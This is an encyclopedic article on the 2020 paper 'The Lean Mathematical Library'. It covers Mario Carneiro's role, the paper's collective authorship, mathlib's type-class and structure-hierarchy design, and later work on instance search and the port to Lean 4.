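# Mario Carneiro and "The Lean Mathematical Library" (CPP 2020)

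## Carneiro, mathlib and the writing of the paper, 2017 to January 2020

*The Lean mathematical library* (2019), by the mathlib Community, is a research paper about mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in which a computer has checked every proof. It came out as a preprint in October 2019 and then in the proceedings of Certified Programs and Proofs (CPP), a conference held in New Orleans on 20 and 21 January 2020. The paper has no individual authors, but its acknowledgments list 73 people who had contributed to the library, including Mario Carneiro, then a doctoral student in logic. He and Johannes Hölzl were mathlib's first leaders.

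### Lean and its kernel

Lean is one of several proof assistants, programs in which people or AI systems write definitions and proofs that the computer checks step by step. Leonardo de Moura began it in 2013 and developed it with a team at Microsoft Research. In *What is the point of Lean's mathematics library?*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard (2021) introduced Lean to a general audience as a way of modelling mathematics on a computer, and compared it with the typesetting program LaTeX. LaTeX turns written mathematics into a readable page, whereas Lean can check its logic.

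Here is a statement from the mathlib paper, in the syntax of Lean 3, the version then in use:

```
lemma dim_fin_fun (n : ℕ) : dim K (fin n → K) = n
```

The word after "lemma" is only a label. The brackets introduce an arbitrary natural number n, and the claim comes after the second colon. K is a field, meaning a number system with division, such as the real numbers. `fin n → K` is the space of all lists of n elements of K, and the claim is that this space has dimension n. Lean accepts the lemma only if a proof follows.

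Every object in Lean has a type. A natural number n, for example, has type ℕ. The type `fin n` has exactly n elements, so there is a different type for each n. Lean's logical foundation is called dependent type theory because types can depend on values in this way. Some other proof assistants, such as Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light, use simple type theory, which does not allow a type of lists of length n where n is a variable. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type, so Lean checks a proof by checking its type.

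The kernel makes that final check. Lean's developers kept it small on purpose, and listed a small trusted kernel among the system's basic features in introductory slides (Lean project, 2015). They did so because users build many proofs with tactics, programs that construct part of a proof automatically, and tactics can have bugs. If a faulty tactic produces a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it. A bug in the kernel would be more serious, so some people write external checkers, separate programs that recheck Lean's proofs (Carneiro later wrote one, Lean4Lean). No checker can determine whether a definition means what its author intended, so people still have to read the definitions.

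The lemma above also shows why users need a library. Before a user can state it, somebody has to define fields, vector spaces and dimension, and prove that any two bases of a vector space have the same size, since otherwise its dimension would not be well defined. A formal library stores this work so that the next user can start from it.

### How mathlib began

Lean 3 came out in early 2017 with its own core library. That summer the developers moved much of this library into a separate repository, which became the base for mathlib. They did so because de Moura wanted more flexibility, according to Hölzl (2018), *mathlib*, a set of slides for a talk in Aarhus. Carneiro and Hölzl led the new project at Carnegie Mellon University. Carneiro had worked on formal proofs since 2013 and was a maintainer of Metamath, according to the short biography in Carneiro (2021), *Porting Mathlib*. Metamath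 is a proof system whose main library builds on set theory and whose users must spell out nearly every step. In it he had proved 37 of the 100 theorems that the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk lists as targets for proof assistants.

The first general account of the new library was "The Lean 3 mathematical library (mathlib)", a talk at ICMS 2018, a congress on mathematical software. Carneiro posted its abstract to the Lean community's public chat on 27 July, the day after the talk (Carneiro 2018, in *ICMS 2018*). The abstract covers number theory, algebra, topology, analysis and set theory, then support for verified programming with lists, maps and arrays, and then tactics for arithmetic and for equations in commutative rings. Fifteen months later, the community paper gave a longer account of the library under almost the same title. It includes a section on how contributors organise their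 work, which the 2018 abstract does not mention.

In a presentation that year, Carneiro had set out two aims for mathlib: to be a standard library for people who program in Lean, and to be a library of formal mathematics. Looking back in 2021, he found that the mathematical aim had received far more attention. He attributed this partly to the name, partly to publicity by Buzzard and others, which had drawn in an unusual number of pure mathematicians, and partly to Lean 3, which ran programs too slowly for optimised data structures to be worth the trouble.

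It is harder to establish how much of the early mathlib was new. According to the 2018 abstract, it was "rewritten from the ground up". In 2021 Carneiro described it as loosely based on the Lean 2 library but written by hand from scratch. He explained that the elaborator, the component that fills in details a user leaves out, did much less in Lean 3 than in Lean 2, because the older design had caused confusing error messages and fragile proofs. An old file run in Lean 3 would show an error on about every other lemma. So he and the other contributors brought the content over themselves, the important parts first, and within a year mathlib had absorbed all of the Lean 2 library's roughly 40,000 lines.

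Carneiro and Jeremy Avigad gave a more complicated history when Yury Kudryashov (2019), in *How old is mathlib?*, asked the chat how old the project was. Carneiro replied that mathlib had grown out of an earlier repository called library_dev, whose commits went back to September 2016, and that he doubted any Lean library since the first had truly started from scratch. Avigad, who had helped to develop the Lean 2 library, added that mathlib combined library_dev with Lean's core library, that most of both came from Lean 2 code of about 2014, and that some parts went back to the first version of Lean. He wrote that Carneiro "rewrote a lot" when he took over, but that much survived: the basic algebraic structures from semigroups to ordered fields, sets, lists, finite sets, the natural numbers and the integers.

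These accounts are consistent if "from scratch" refers to rewriting the proofs and not to devising the mathematics. Someone had to redo the proofs by hand because the old ones broke, but the underlying definitions could still be the old ones. Avigad's version is the more careful of the two, and Carneiro's own reply in 2019 is closer to it than to the 2018 slogan, so it would be wrong to conclude that he designed the library from nothing.

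mathlib grew quickly. Buzzard recalled in the same 2019 discussion that when he started with Lean, just over two years before, it did not even have the complex numbers. In his 2018 slides, Hölzl counted about 54,000 lines in January of that year and about 92,000 at the time of the talk, and wrote that he and Carneiro were maintaining the library. The mathlib Community reported growth from 15,000 to 130,000 lines over two years in the October 2019 version of the paper, and raised the second number to 140,000 in the final version. The paper's counts exclude blank lines and comments, but its growth chart includes them, along with auxiliary files. Hölzl did not state his method, so the figures are not directly comparable.

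By then two maintainers were no longer enough, and eleven people could approve changes. In early 2026, the page for today's Mathlib (*mathlib4*) on Reservoir, Lean's package index, still listed Carneiro as a maintainer, with tactics, type theory and proof engineering among his areas. It listed Hölzl as a past maintainer.

### October and November 2019

On 2 October 2019 Robert Lewis (2019) announced on the public chat, in *paper about mathlib*, that a group was trying to write up the library's design and organisation. He did not name the other members. Lewis had written mathlib's tactic for linear inequalities and its theory of p-adic numbers. He asked for help documenting code that nobody had yet explained and making pictures of the library's structure. Patrick Massot, another contributor, soon produced a graph of which files import which. Lewis thought it too large for legible labels and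 hoped for a sensible use of colour instead.

A full draft was ready on 14 October, twelve days after the call, though the group had clearly begun writing before the call. Lewis invited comments and asked people not to share the draft on Twitter. On 21 October he posted a revised public version and submitted it to the preprint server arXiv. On 27 November he reported that CPP had accepted the paper, and he congratulated his coauthors.

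Lewis had explained in the first post that mathlib had around 65 contributors and that the group did not want to credit the paper to only some of them. His plan was to name everyone in the acknowledgments and list no official authors. A footnote on the first page of the paper gives the same reason for using what it calls "a collective pseudonym".

The acknowledgments name everyone who had authored a commit (a recorded change to the code) in the mathlib repository or was credited as an author in a mathlib file. There were 68 such people in the October version and 73 in the final one. The list includes de Moura, professors, and students who may have added a single lemma. It is a fair and easily checked record of who built the library, but someone on it need not have written or even read any of the paper.

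### What ties Carneiro to the paper

Neither the paper nor the chat thread about its writing connects Carneiro with any particular passage. He did not post in the thread, but that proves little about his part in the writing, because the thread carried announcements and requests while the drafting went on elsewhere. He maintained Metamath, so he may have written the paper's paragraph on it, but that is a guess.

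The evidence for his work on the library is much better. In its short history of the project, the mathlib Community names only him and Hölzl as the initial leaders. The paper also cites his "Formalizing Computability Theory via Partial Recursive Functions" (2019) as the source of mathlib's computability library. Computability theory is the study of which problems a computer program can solve at all, and the best-known theorem in that part of mathlib is that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. The computability folder held 4,203 of mathlib's 131,256 lines in October 2019, about 3 per cent. A chart in the paper plots commits over time by the 20 most active authors, but commits measure activity in the code, so the chart can't be used to tell who drafted the paper's text.

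Carneiro's tactics probably reached more users than his computability theory did. Hölzl credited two of them to him, `ring` and `abel`. `ring` proves equations that hold in every commutative ring, such as (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², by rewriting both sides into a standard form and comparing the results. `abel` does the same for commutative groups, where only addition and subtraction are available. Both follow a method by Benjamin Grégoire and Assia Mahboubi, except that Carneiro's tactics write out a proof of every rewriting step for the kernel to check, whereas Grégoire and Mahboubi had the proof assistant run a verified normalising program inside its own logic. `ring` began with requests from users who were tired of proving trivial algebra by hand, and "The Lean Mathematical Library" presents such exchanges between mathematicians and programmers as the usual origin of mathlib's tactics.

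### Carneiro on collective authorship, 2024

Carneiro returned to the question of authorship five years later, during the Equational Theories Project, a large collaboration in Lean run by the mathematician Terence Tao. On 5 October 2024 Shreyas Srinivas (2024), in *Authorship, Security, and Red Teaming Project vulnerabil...*, pointed out that the usual idea of an author does not work at that scale. An author is supposed to take responsibility for a paper's contents, and no single person can vouch for contributions that run to 100,000 lines each.

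Tao leaned towards a pseudonym. He had taken part in the Polymath projects, open online mathematics collaborations that published as "D.H.J. Polymath" and listed the participants on a web page. Carneiro objected, recalling a talk whose speaker had argued that the Polymath name was a bad idea because in practice it had concentrated attention on the famous people in charge. He saw little difference between using such a name and crediting no one. The web listing had not lasted well either, and Tao agreed that the Polymath wiki had no permanent host.

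Carneiro then brought up the mathlib paper himself. He wrote that it had posed a similar dilemma, but that it at least printed the "real author list" in an appendix, where the names could not vanish with a website. The printed list answers the complaint about permanence but not the other complaint, since a reader who sees "The mathlib Community" on the first page will still remember whichever names they already knew. By calling it the "real author list", Carneiro also gave the acknowledgments a meaning they did not have in 2019, when Lewis had written that none of the contributors would be official authors.

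Tao gave a practical argument against his own first preference. Many Polymath contributors, including Tao, had been unable to count the Polymath papers in internal reviews at their universities because the rules required a named author. Carneiro answered that this was even more damaging for researchers early in their careers, as he had been when the mathlib paper appeared. He proposed that if mathematicians now do big projects with many people, their papers should list many names. Tao found that reasonable, and by the next day he was suggesting an alphabetical list of authors under their real names, with an appendix like film credits showing who had done what.

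## The design that the paper set out

The 73 people in the acknowledgments all contributed to one library, and much of the paper explains how their work fitted together. Mathematicians prove a fact about rings (systems with addition, subtraction and multiplication) once, then use it for integers, polynomials or matrices without stating that these are rings. In a proof assistant, each use requires a proof that the integers, for example, form a ring. In mathlib, Lean supplies this proof automatically through type classes.

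### Type classes

A type class is a declared kind of structure, such as "ring", that a type can have. The idea came from the programming language Haskell, and users of Isabelle and Coq had already applied it to mathematics. A Lean class works like a form. The form for "ring" has blanks for addition, multiplication, zero, one and negation, and for proofs of the laws that these must obey. When somebody fills in the form for the integers and registers it, the result is an instance.

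Suppose a user writes x + y, where x and y are integers. The plus sign stands for a general addition function with two hidden arguments. The first is the type of the things being added, and the second is a record of how to add them. Lean gets the type from x and y, then searches its database for a record of addition on the integers. If it doesn't find one directly, it tries rules such as "every ring has an addition", which makes it search for a ring structure on the integers instead. If that search fails, Lean goes back and tries another rule. When a search succeeds, Lean fills in the second hidden argument, and x + y means integer addition. The textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* describes the same process in the current version of Lean.

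General theorems use the same search. Here is a simplified one:

```
lemma mul_zero {R : Type} [ring R] (a : R) : a * 0 = 0
```

The square brackets mean that Lean finds the ring structure on R by itself. If a user applies the lemma to an integer, R becomes ℤ, Lean finds the ring instance for ℤ, and the lemma holds there without a new proof. Instances can also build on one another. *Formalising perfectoid spaces* (Buzzard, Commelin and Massot, 2020) gives the example of a rule that turns group structures on G and H into one on the pairs G × H. Lean can apply that rule repeatedly, so nobody has to register group structures on triples or quadruples by hand.

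The mathlib Community calls this network a "structure hierarchy" because the usual name, "algebraic hierarchy", suggests only the groups, rings and fields of a first algebra course. In mathlib the real numbers are also a metric space, a normed space and a topological space, and the library has to keep track of maps between structures as well. At the time the hierarchy contained 201 unary classes, which describe a single type. Other classes relate two types, such as a ring of scalars and a space of vectors. A file that imported all of mathlib had access to 386 classes and 4,256 instances, enough to make some searches slow.

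### Three ways to define a group

A group is a set X with an operation ∘ that obeys certain laws. Whoever writes the definition in Lean has to decide which parts to expose as parameters and which to pack inside:

- `Group` is bundled. One object contains both the set and the operation.
- `group X` is semi-bundled. The set is a parameter, and the operation is inside.
- `is_group X ∘` is unbundled. Both are parameters, and the definition only states that the laws hold.

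These forms are mathematically equivalent, but Lean's search depends only on the parameters. `Group` has none, so any group in the library would satisfy a search for it. A search for `group X` looks for a group structure on a particular set, and the library can register one standard structure for that set. mathlib mainly uses this middle form.

The paper's argument against unbundling further concerns the simplifier, a tactic called `simp` that rewrites expressions using a stock of known equations. It looks for a part of the expression that matches the left side of an equation and replaces it with the right side. In unbundled form, the commutative law is

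f x y = f y x, for any f that makes X a commutative group.

Since f can be any function, almost everything matches. The expression 2 * 7 matches if f is multiplication. But the number 7 alone also matches, if f is the function that ignores both inputs and returns 7. After each match Lean has to search for a proof that f gives a commutative group, and it usually fails only after a good deal of work. In semi-bundled form the law is

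add X m x y = add X m y x,

where m is the record of the group structure. Here `add` is a fixed name, so `simp` needs to consider only the places where that name appears.

The mathlib Community describes the unbundled version as a performance problem. Van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis (2020) report a stricter limit in *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics*, where they explain that Lean's simplifier will not use an equation whose left side begins with a variable function. They added an automatic check for such lemmas. On either account, the unbundled law would have been of little use to `simp`.

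The middle form has a drawback too. It allows only one standard group structure per type, but many types have both an addition and a multiplication. mathlib therefore has separate classes, `add_group` and `group`, and generates the additive lemmas automatically from the multiplicative ones. In a 2018 talk, when mathlib had about 51,000 lines, Hölzl listed this duplication among the problems with type classes. He suggested using unbundled definitions instead, because one definition would then cover both operations. The paper's matching argument is a good reason not to have followed that suggestion, though the duplication remains.

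### Two routes to one topology

A metric on a space is a distance function, and a topology is a choice of which sets count as open. Every metric determines a topology, in which a set is open if each of its points has a ball around it that lies inside the set.

If X and Y are metric spaces, there are two ways to get a topology on the pairs X × Y. One combines the two distances into a distance between pairs, for example by taking the larger, and uses the topology of that distance. The other takes the topologies of X and Y and forms their product. This is a diamond, a place in the hierarchy where two routes lead from one structure to the same weaker structure.

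Both routes give the same topology, but that is a theorem, and Lean doesn't use theorems of this kind during an instance search. It treats two things as the same only if they are definitionally equal, meaning they agree once Lean has unfolded their definitions. With the textbook definition of a metric space, the two topologies on X × Y are not definitionally equal. Lean could therefore fail to apply a theorem about the product topology to X × Y, because it had derived the topology there from the distance.

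mathlib gets round this by putting the topology inside the metric space. The record for a metric space contains the distance, the laws of distance, a topology, and a proof that this topology is the one the distance determines. To make X × Y a metric space, the library fills in the record as follows:

1. It supplies the combined distance and proves the laws.
2. For the topology, it supplies the product of the topologies already stored in X and Y.
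3. For the proof of agreement, it supplies the theorem that the two routes give the same result.

When Lean later looks up the topology of X × Y as a metric space, it gets the stored one, which is the product topology by definition, so both routes now give the same topology. Buzzard and colleagues point out that the total mathematical work is unchanged, because someone had to prove the theorem either way. Defining a single metric space is also no harder than before, since Lean can fill in the topology from the distance by default.

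As a general rule, going from a richer structure to a poorer one should only discard information, never construct anything. *Hierarchies*, a chapter of a Lean community textbook on today's Mathlib, teaches this rule as "forgetful inheritance". It also explains that most diamonds are harmless. If both routes end in just a statement with a proof, they cannot conflict, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal.

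The problem arises with data, of which topologies are only one example. For natural numbers n and m, the product n · m can mean m added to itself n times, which makes sense in any commutative group, or ordinary multiplication. According to Baanen (2022), in *Use and abuse of instance parameters in the Lean mathematical library*, mathlib had dealt with this in the same way by 2022. The class for additive structures stores its own multiplication by natural numbers, with a proof that it agrees with repeated addition.

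The metric-space design predates the paper. Hölzl had presented both the problem and the solution in his 2018 talk, and Buzzard and colleagues note that Coq and Isabelle already had similar tricks. None of these sources connects the metric-space design with Carneiro, but Hölzl's slides do record his view on another part of the design, the construction of the real numbers. Hölzl had constructed them from the rationals by a very general method, using uniform spaces, and he noted that Carneiro wanted to go back to Cauchy sequences, which are more elementary. The paper describes the reals as defined by "Cauchy completion", so the library seems to have adopted the approach Carneiro wanted.

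### Maps between structures

A similar choice arises for morphisms, the functions that respect a structure. For example, a group homomorphism from A to B is a function f with f(x ∘ y) = f(x) ∘ f(y). The library can leave f as an ordinary function and have Lean search for a proof that it is a homomorphism. Or it can define a new type, Hom(A, B), whose elements each pair a function with this proof. The mathlib Community considers both options workable and says that mathlib had traces of both, but it prefers the second, bundled form.

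One reason for bundling morphisms is composition. Composing two homomorphisms gives another homomorphism, but Lean has difficulty using that fact in a search. Any function f equals f composed with the identity function, so a rule for compositions would apply to f, then to the two pieces, and so on without end, as Baanen explains. With bundled morphisms, the user composes two elements of Hom types with a special operator. The result includes the proof that it is a homomorphism, so Lean doesn't need to search for one.

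The other reason is that the morphisms often form an interesting structure themselves. The linear maps between two vector spaces can be added and scaled, so they form a vector space. mathlib uses this to prove that linear maps from Rⁿ to Rᵐ correspond exactly to m × n matrices. Such a theorem is much easier to state when the linear maps already form a type.

But bundling led to a lot of repetition. Every ring homomorphism is also a homomorphism for multiplication alone, but in Lean these were two unrelated types, so contributors had to copy each lemma from one to the other by hand. Baanen later designed a class for types of morphisms so that one lemma could cover all of them. Mathlib today still does not bundle everything. It treats continuity mainly as a property of an ordinary function, partly because mathematicians think of continuity that way.

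### Classical logic and tactics written in Lean

mathlib uses classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false even if nobody has a method for finding out which. Most mathematicians work this way without thinking about it. Constructive logic is stricter and would rule out, for instance, mathlib's theorem that every vector space has a basis. But a program still needs a method. To run "if p then a else b", a computer has to determine whether p holds. mathlib handles this with another type class, `decidable`, whose instances are procedures for deciding particular statements. Lean looks for such a procedure in the usual way, and a proof that does not need to run can fall back on classical logic.

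The other choice was to make tactics part of the library. In many proof assistants, specialists write the automation as part of the system or as plug-ins in another language. Lean 3 let users write tactics in Lean itself, and almost all of mathlib's were ordinary library files, though the core of `simp` was one of three exceptions. Some tactics were large, such as `linarith`, which proves linear inequalities. Others removed a single small inconvenience. For example, Lean does not treat a natural number as an integer until someone converts it, so an inequality between sums can fill up with conversion symbols, which `norm_cast` clears away. The mathlib Community presents this as a change of outlook, in which writing tactics is part of designing a library. A contributor who kept meeting the same tedious step could add a tactic for it without waiting for a new version of Lean.

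### Comparison with other libraries

The library most similar to mathlib was Mathematical Components, which has about 110,000 lines and is written for Coq, whose logical foundation is very similar to Lean's. The library is best known for a formal proof of the odd order theorem, a long and difficult result about finite groups. It organises its algebra with canonical structures, which work well with fully bundled definitions. To find a group whose underlying set is the integers, for example, Coq looks up the one registered for that set. The designers took care to avoid the kind of open-ended search that mathlib relies on. The library is also constructive throughout, which lets Coq verify many steps by computing.

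In exchange, its users have more to write out. They must separately declare the integers to be a commutative group, a ring, a commutative ring and so on, while in mathlib a single declaration covers the weaker structures too. Many properties also need two versions, one as a statement and one as a true-or-false value that Coq can compute. Mathlib avoids this duplication by using the `decidable` class.

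Isabelle was far larger, with about 900,000 lines in its main library and another 2.3 million in its archive of contributed proofs. Much of mathlib's hierarchy, including its topology and measure theory, followed Isabelle's. The paper also describes Isabelle's automation as "much more powerful". Isabelle can pass a problem to outside provers and rebuild their proofs for its own checker.

Isabelle's weakness, on this account, is its simple type theory. It deals very well with fixed structures such as the real numbers, but it has no type of integers modulo a variable m, so Isabelle's tools for rings do not apply to those integers directly. Isabelle provides locales for such cases, but using them gives up some of the convenience of types. One user moved from Isabelle to Lean because of this limitation, as they wanted to formalise the Gromov–Hausdorff space, whose points are themselves metric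 spaces.

The paper also covers libraries based on set theory, such as Metamath and Mizar. Set theory is familiar to mathematicians, and programs that check proofs in it are fairly easy to write. Several programs can check all of Metamath's main library in a few seconds. But types let users leave out details that the system can infer, and they expose mistakes such as giving a function the wrong kind of input.

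The paper makes only a modest claim to originality, that its authors knew of no other library combining mathlib's dependent types, classical mathematics, useful automation and large connected hierarchy. That seems fair, since the paper credits earlier systems for most of the individual ideas. Its case for type classes looks weaker in light of later experience. In 2022 Baanen listed the awkward choices about bundling and the duplicated additive and multiplicative theory as drawbacks of type classes that canonical structures and locales do not have.

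### Who decides what goes in

In December 2019, anyone could propose a change to mathlib on GitHub, a code-sharing site, or comment on someone else's proposal. More casual discussion happened on Zulip, the community's public chat, which had a channel for beginners' questions. The eleven maintainers each approved changes in their own areas of expertise.

All of this work went into one connected library. For example, the lemma `dim_fin_fun` relies on cardinals, the numbers set theorists use for the sizes of infinite sets, because some vector spaces have infinite dimension and mathlib therefore measures dimension with cardinals. Hölzl's slides credit the theory of cardinals to Carneiro. New projects also benefited from the connected library. In 2019 a team formalised the solution of the cap set problem, a question in combinatorics, and added a good deal of linear algebra to mathlib. When a short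 proof of the sensitivity conjecture appeared later that year, community members formalised it within days in under 450 lines, partly by reusing that linear algebra.

The paper's introduction says that there is "no central organization to mathlib". This is true of the library's direction, since no institute or research group set its goals and people formalised whatever interested them, but it is not true of decisions about what to accept. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) write in *Growing Mathlib* that the library has required review since its beginning and that the maintainers "have the final say". The Lean community's *Maintainer team*, a page from the Lean 3 period, makes them responsible for a cohesive design and explains that current maintainers invite new ones. The maintainers are therefore a central body that chooses its own members, even if they are volunteers spread over many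 universities. A later passage in the paper, which speaks of "little central control" over content, is more accurate.

The design required some central control. Lean 3 could search forever if the instances formed a loop, so the whole network had to be free of loops. One careless instance could break proofs in files that its author had never opened. The kernel cannot catch this, because such an instance may be mathematically correct, and it cannot detect whether a new definition has created a bad diamond. Van Doorn and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such mistakes got past even experienced reviewers, and that the library's growth was threatening to overwhelm the maintainers. Their automatic checks ran on every proposed change and took over part of the work, but a maintainer still had to approve each change.

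## How the paper was received and how its design held up, 2020 to 2026

People who worked on other proof assistants commented on the paper before publication. Besides CPP's anonymous referees, the mathlib Community thanks Jasmin Blanchette, who had helped connect Isabelle to outside provers; Assia Mahboubi, a co-author of the Mathematical Components handbook; and Josef Urban, who had cross-checked Mizar's proofs with automated provers.

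Later papers often cite the paper just to identify the library. *Formalising the Bruhat-Tits Tree* (2025) and *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026) both do this, although they use the later Lean 4 version. Such citations are evidence that people use the library, but they don't show that anyone accepted the paper's arguments about design. The same is true of press coverage such as Quanta magazine's October 2020 article on mathlib.

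Some researchers did take up the technical questions. In 2020, Reynald Affeldt and five colleagues, working in Coq, published *Competing inheritance paths in dependent type theory*, which deals with the difficulty that had led mathlib to store a topology inside every metric space. Baanen cites them for the principle of forgetful inheritance and uses mathlib's metric spaces as an example. The Coq work supports the paper's design because a second group had met the same difficulty in another system. The most detailed responses, however, came from people who already worked on Lean, and they began with the weaknesses acknowledged in the paper.

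### Loops, repeated paths and backward search

The paper lists three problems with Lean 3's search for instances. The first is loops, such as when one rule derives structure A from B and another derives B from A. mathlib banned loops, which meant giving up some useful rules. Selsam, Ullrich and de Moura (2020), in *Tabled Typeclass Resolution*, give the example of finite sets and finite multisets, which can have repeated elements. It would be handy for Lean to convert each into the other automatically, but in Lean 3 the library had to pick one direction.

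The second problem is that Lean 3 repeats searches, because it doesn't record which structures it has already searched without success. A row of 20 diamonds, each starting where the previous one ends, contains only 61 structures, 21 at the ends of diamonds and 40 at the sides. But a path can go left or right at every diamond, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths from one end of the row to the other. If no solution exists, Lean 3 tries them all.

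mathlib's real diamonds were less regular, but the effect was similar. In a small part of the hierarchy, Selsam and colleagues counted almost 400 paths from one ordered structure down to plain addition. Some innocent-looking searches took more than ten seconds and went through the same group of diamonds over 25,000 times.

Their solution, which they built into Lean 4, is to keep a table of goals:

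1. When Lean meets a goal for the first time, it adds the goal to the table, pauses what it was doing and starts a search for that goal.
2. When it meets the same goal again, it starts no new search. It uses any answers already in the table, or waits if there are none.
3. When it finds a new answer, it adds this to the table and resumes every line of search that was waiting for it.

In the row of 20 diamonds, Lean now searches for each of the 61 structures once and tries 80 rules in all, four per diamond. Loops also no longer make the search run forever. If a goal comes up again while Lean is still working on it, that line of search waits, and if nothing else produces an answer, the whole search fails. Lean has to store more than the first answer to each goal, because the first may not fit the rest of the problem when a later one does.

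Selsam and colleagues tested the method on artificial towers of diamonds. The time taken by Lean 3, Coq, Agda and Scala grew exponentially with the tower's height, while Lean 4's did not. The researchers could not translate realistic mathlib searches into the other systems, or even into Lean 4, so the experiment confirmed the theory but did not measure the benefit to mathlib.

They also cite the mathlib paper for identifying instance search as one of the main obstacles to the library's growth. The paper's own assessment was milder, saying that the first two problems "seem dire" but that caching and fast C++ code had kept them manageable. Selsam and colleagues had good information of their own, though. De Moura and Ullrich both appear in the mathlib paper's list of contributors, and in their acknowledgments the group thanks Carneiro and 14 other users for help in understanding the troublesome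 cases.

With the table, a search is guaranteed to end only if its goals stay below some fixed size. If a rule derived a structure on T from one on lists of T, Lean would search for a structure on lists of T, then on lists of lists of T, and so on, and each goal would be new.

The third problem is that Lean reasons only backward from the goal. Suppose G is a group and Lean needs a multiplication on G. A monoid would supply one, a ring would supply a monoid, and a field would supply a ring, so Lean may search all the way up to normed fields before it tries the group it was given. The paper suggested combining this with forward reasoning from the group. Tabling stops Lean from repeating the search but doesn't prevent the first one. In 2025 Baanen and colleagues reported that a search still fails only after Lean has explored every possibility, and that the number of possibilities grows with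 the hierarchy.

Contributors have since made instance search faster by changing the library. Mathlib used to have a class for ordered commutative monoids, which combined an operation, an order and the laws connecting them. With classes of this kind, six algebraic structures and four kinds of order would give 24 combinations, and a search for a plain commutative monoid would go through those too. Yuyang Zhao split these classes up, so theorems now state the algebraic structure, the order and the connecting laws as separate assumptions. Each search covers less ground, and if one fails, Lean can abandon the others. The change cut the time spent on instance search by 20 per cent and made the whole library compile 6 per cent faster. A similar change by Baanen to the classes for morphisms made instance search 33 per cent faster.

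Mathlib now follows the paper's advice in modified form. A class such as `CommMonoid` still contains its operation as a field, as the paper recommended, but Mathlib no longer combines algebraic and order structure in a single class.

### Baanen's study of the classes, 2022

By February 2022 mathlib had over 600 classes and 8,000 instances, up from 386 and 4,256 when the paper came out. Baanen concluded that type classes scaled to a library of this size but continued to require time and expertise. Instance search took 10 to 25 per cent of a typical file's compile time.

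Failed searches caused much of the trouble. For instance, the simplifier, `simp`, kept checking whether types had at most one element, which would allow stronger rewriting. They usually had more, and in the worst case `simp` spent over half its time on failed searches. After a change that made it rely on lemmas supplied by users instead, mathlib as a whole compiled about 15 per cent faster. The community also added an automatic check that reports an instance if searches involving it take too long to fail.

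A different fault affects classes with two parameters, such as the class for modules. A module generalises a vector space, with a type R of scalars and a type M of vectors. If the class contained the addition on M, any search for an addition on M could lead Lean to check whether M is a module over some unknown R. Lean might then choose the wrong R and fail. mathlib avoids this by making the addition on M a separate parameter of the class, but this makes statements longer and less natural.

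Baanen's class for types of morphisms removed much of the duplication that the paper's preferred form had caused. Previously, 10 kinds of morphism and 20 operations that they all preserve would have needed 200 lemmas. The new design needs one instance for each kind of morphism and one lemma for each operation, or 30 items in total.

There was no such general fix for bad diamonds. Contributors could fix a particular one by storing extra data, as they did for multiplication by natural numbers, but in 2022 mathlib had no automatic way to find them. The hierarchy was easy to extend, however. To add a class between two others, a contributor moved some components and edited the list of parents. Baanen contrasts this with the packed classes used in Coq, where such a change required a deep understanding of the details or a special tool.

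### The move to Lean 4

Lean 4 was not compatible with Lean 3. The mathlib Community wrote in the paper that the scale of the move was hard to predict but that "it might be possible to automate much of the porting process".

In a July 2021 talk, Carneiro described translation tools that he was developing with Daniel Selsam, Gabriel Ebner and others, with funding from Microsoft Research. mathlib then had 600,000 lines and received about ten proposed changes a day, so its contributors could not easily stop and rewrite everything.

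One tool, binport, exported proofs from Lean 3 in the detailed form that the kernel checks, and rechecked them with Lean 4's kernel. By the time of the talk, this had worked for all of mathlib. But binport produced only compiled files, with no source code for people to read or edit, and it lost the tactics, the notation and the labels that mark equations for `simp` to use.

Another tool, synport, produced source code. Lean 3 files were hard to parse because a file could change the language's syntax partway through, and Carneiro concluded that "to parse lean 3 you have to be lean 3". The group therefore modified Lean 3 to record each file's structure while reading it. Synport turned this record into draft Lean 4 code for people to correct.

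People still had to rewrite the tactics, because Lean 4 handled them too differently for a direct translation, and they wrote some of the basic theory by hand. They also had to match Lean 4's own definitions of things like the natural numbers with mathlib's, and a step that used `simp` in Lean 3 might fail in Lean 4.

In 2021 Carneiro guessed that a port by hand would take "a month or more". Baanen and colleagues credit him with mathport, a program that translated as much of the source files as it could. A small group first rebuilt the common tactics, and in October and November 2022 the community began a coordinated port of the theory files. It ported about a million lines over ten months, at roughly a dozen files a day, and finished in the summer of 2023.

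Projects that depended on mathlib had to wait for it to be ported to Lean 4. *Formalizing Norm Extensions and Applications to Number Theory* (2023) still used Lean 3 because most of the mathematics it needed had not yet been ported.

Where a faithful translation failed during the port, people wrote a workaround and marked it with a note for later repair. By the end of the port there were well over 5,000 such notes. In early 2025 Baanen, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin dealt with more than two thirds of them, partly because newer versions of Lean had made many of the workarounds unnecessary. About 1,500 remained later that year. A program did much of the translation, but a large group needed most of a year to make the results work, so the guess in the paper was fair.

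### A new kind of diamond

A difficulty with how Lean 4 lays out algebraic structures held up the port for months. The class for rings, for example, inherits from both the class for semirings, which need not have subtraction, and the class for commutative additive groups. In Lean 3, most of mathlib's algebra used a flat layout, in which the record for a ring listed all its components side by side. Lean 4 offered only a nested layout, in which the record for a ring contains a complete semiring record, with negation added separately.

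Lean can get from a ring to its addition by two routes. Through the semiring, it reads out a record that the ring already contains. Through the additive group, it builds a new record from the same zero and addition. Lean 3's logic did not treat a record and its rebuilt copy as definitionally equal. Lean could still check that the two records agreed for a particular ring, such as the integers, by unfolding the definitions, but an arbitrary ring R has no definition to unfold.

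Wieser's *Multiple-inheritance hazards in dependently-typed algebraic hierarchies* (2023) shows the effect on a simple lemma, (−r)m = −(rm), where r is a scalar and m is an element of a module. Every ring R is a module over itself, so the lemma should hold for any two elements of R. With the nested layout and Lean 3's rules, Lean could not apply it there, because the lemma and the module structure reached the addition on R by different routes.

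The fix was a rule called eta for structures, which makes every record definitionally equal to the copy rebuilt from its components. Lean 4's kernel already had this rule for other reasons, but the developers had switched it off during instance search because they feared it would be slow. In February 2023 they let users switch it on where needed, and on 16 May they turned it on everywhere.

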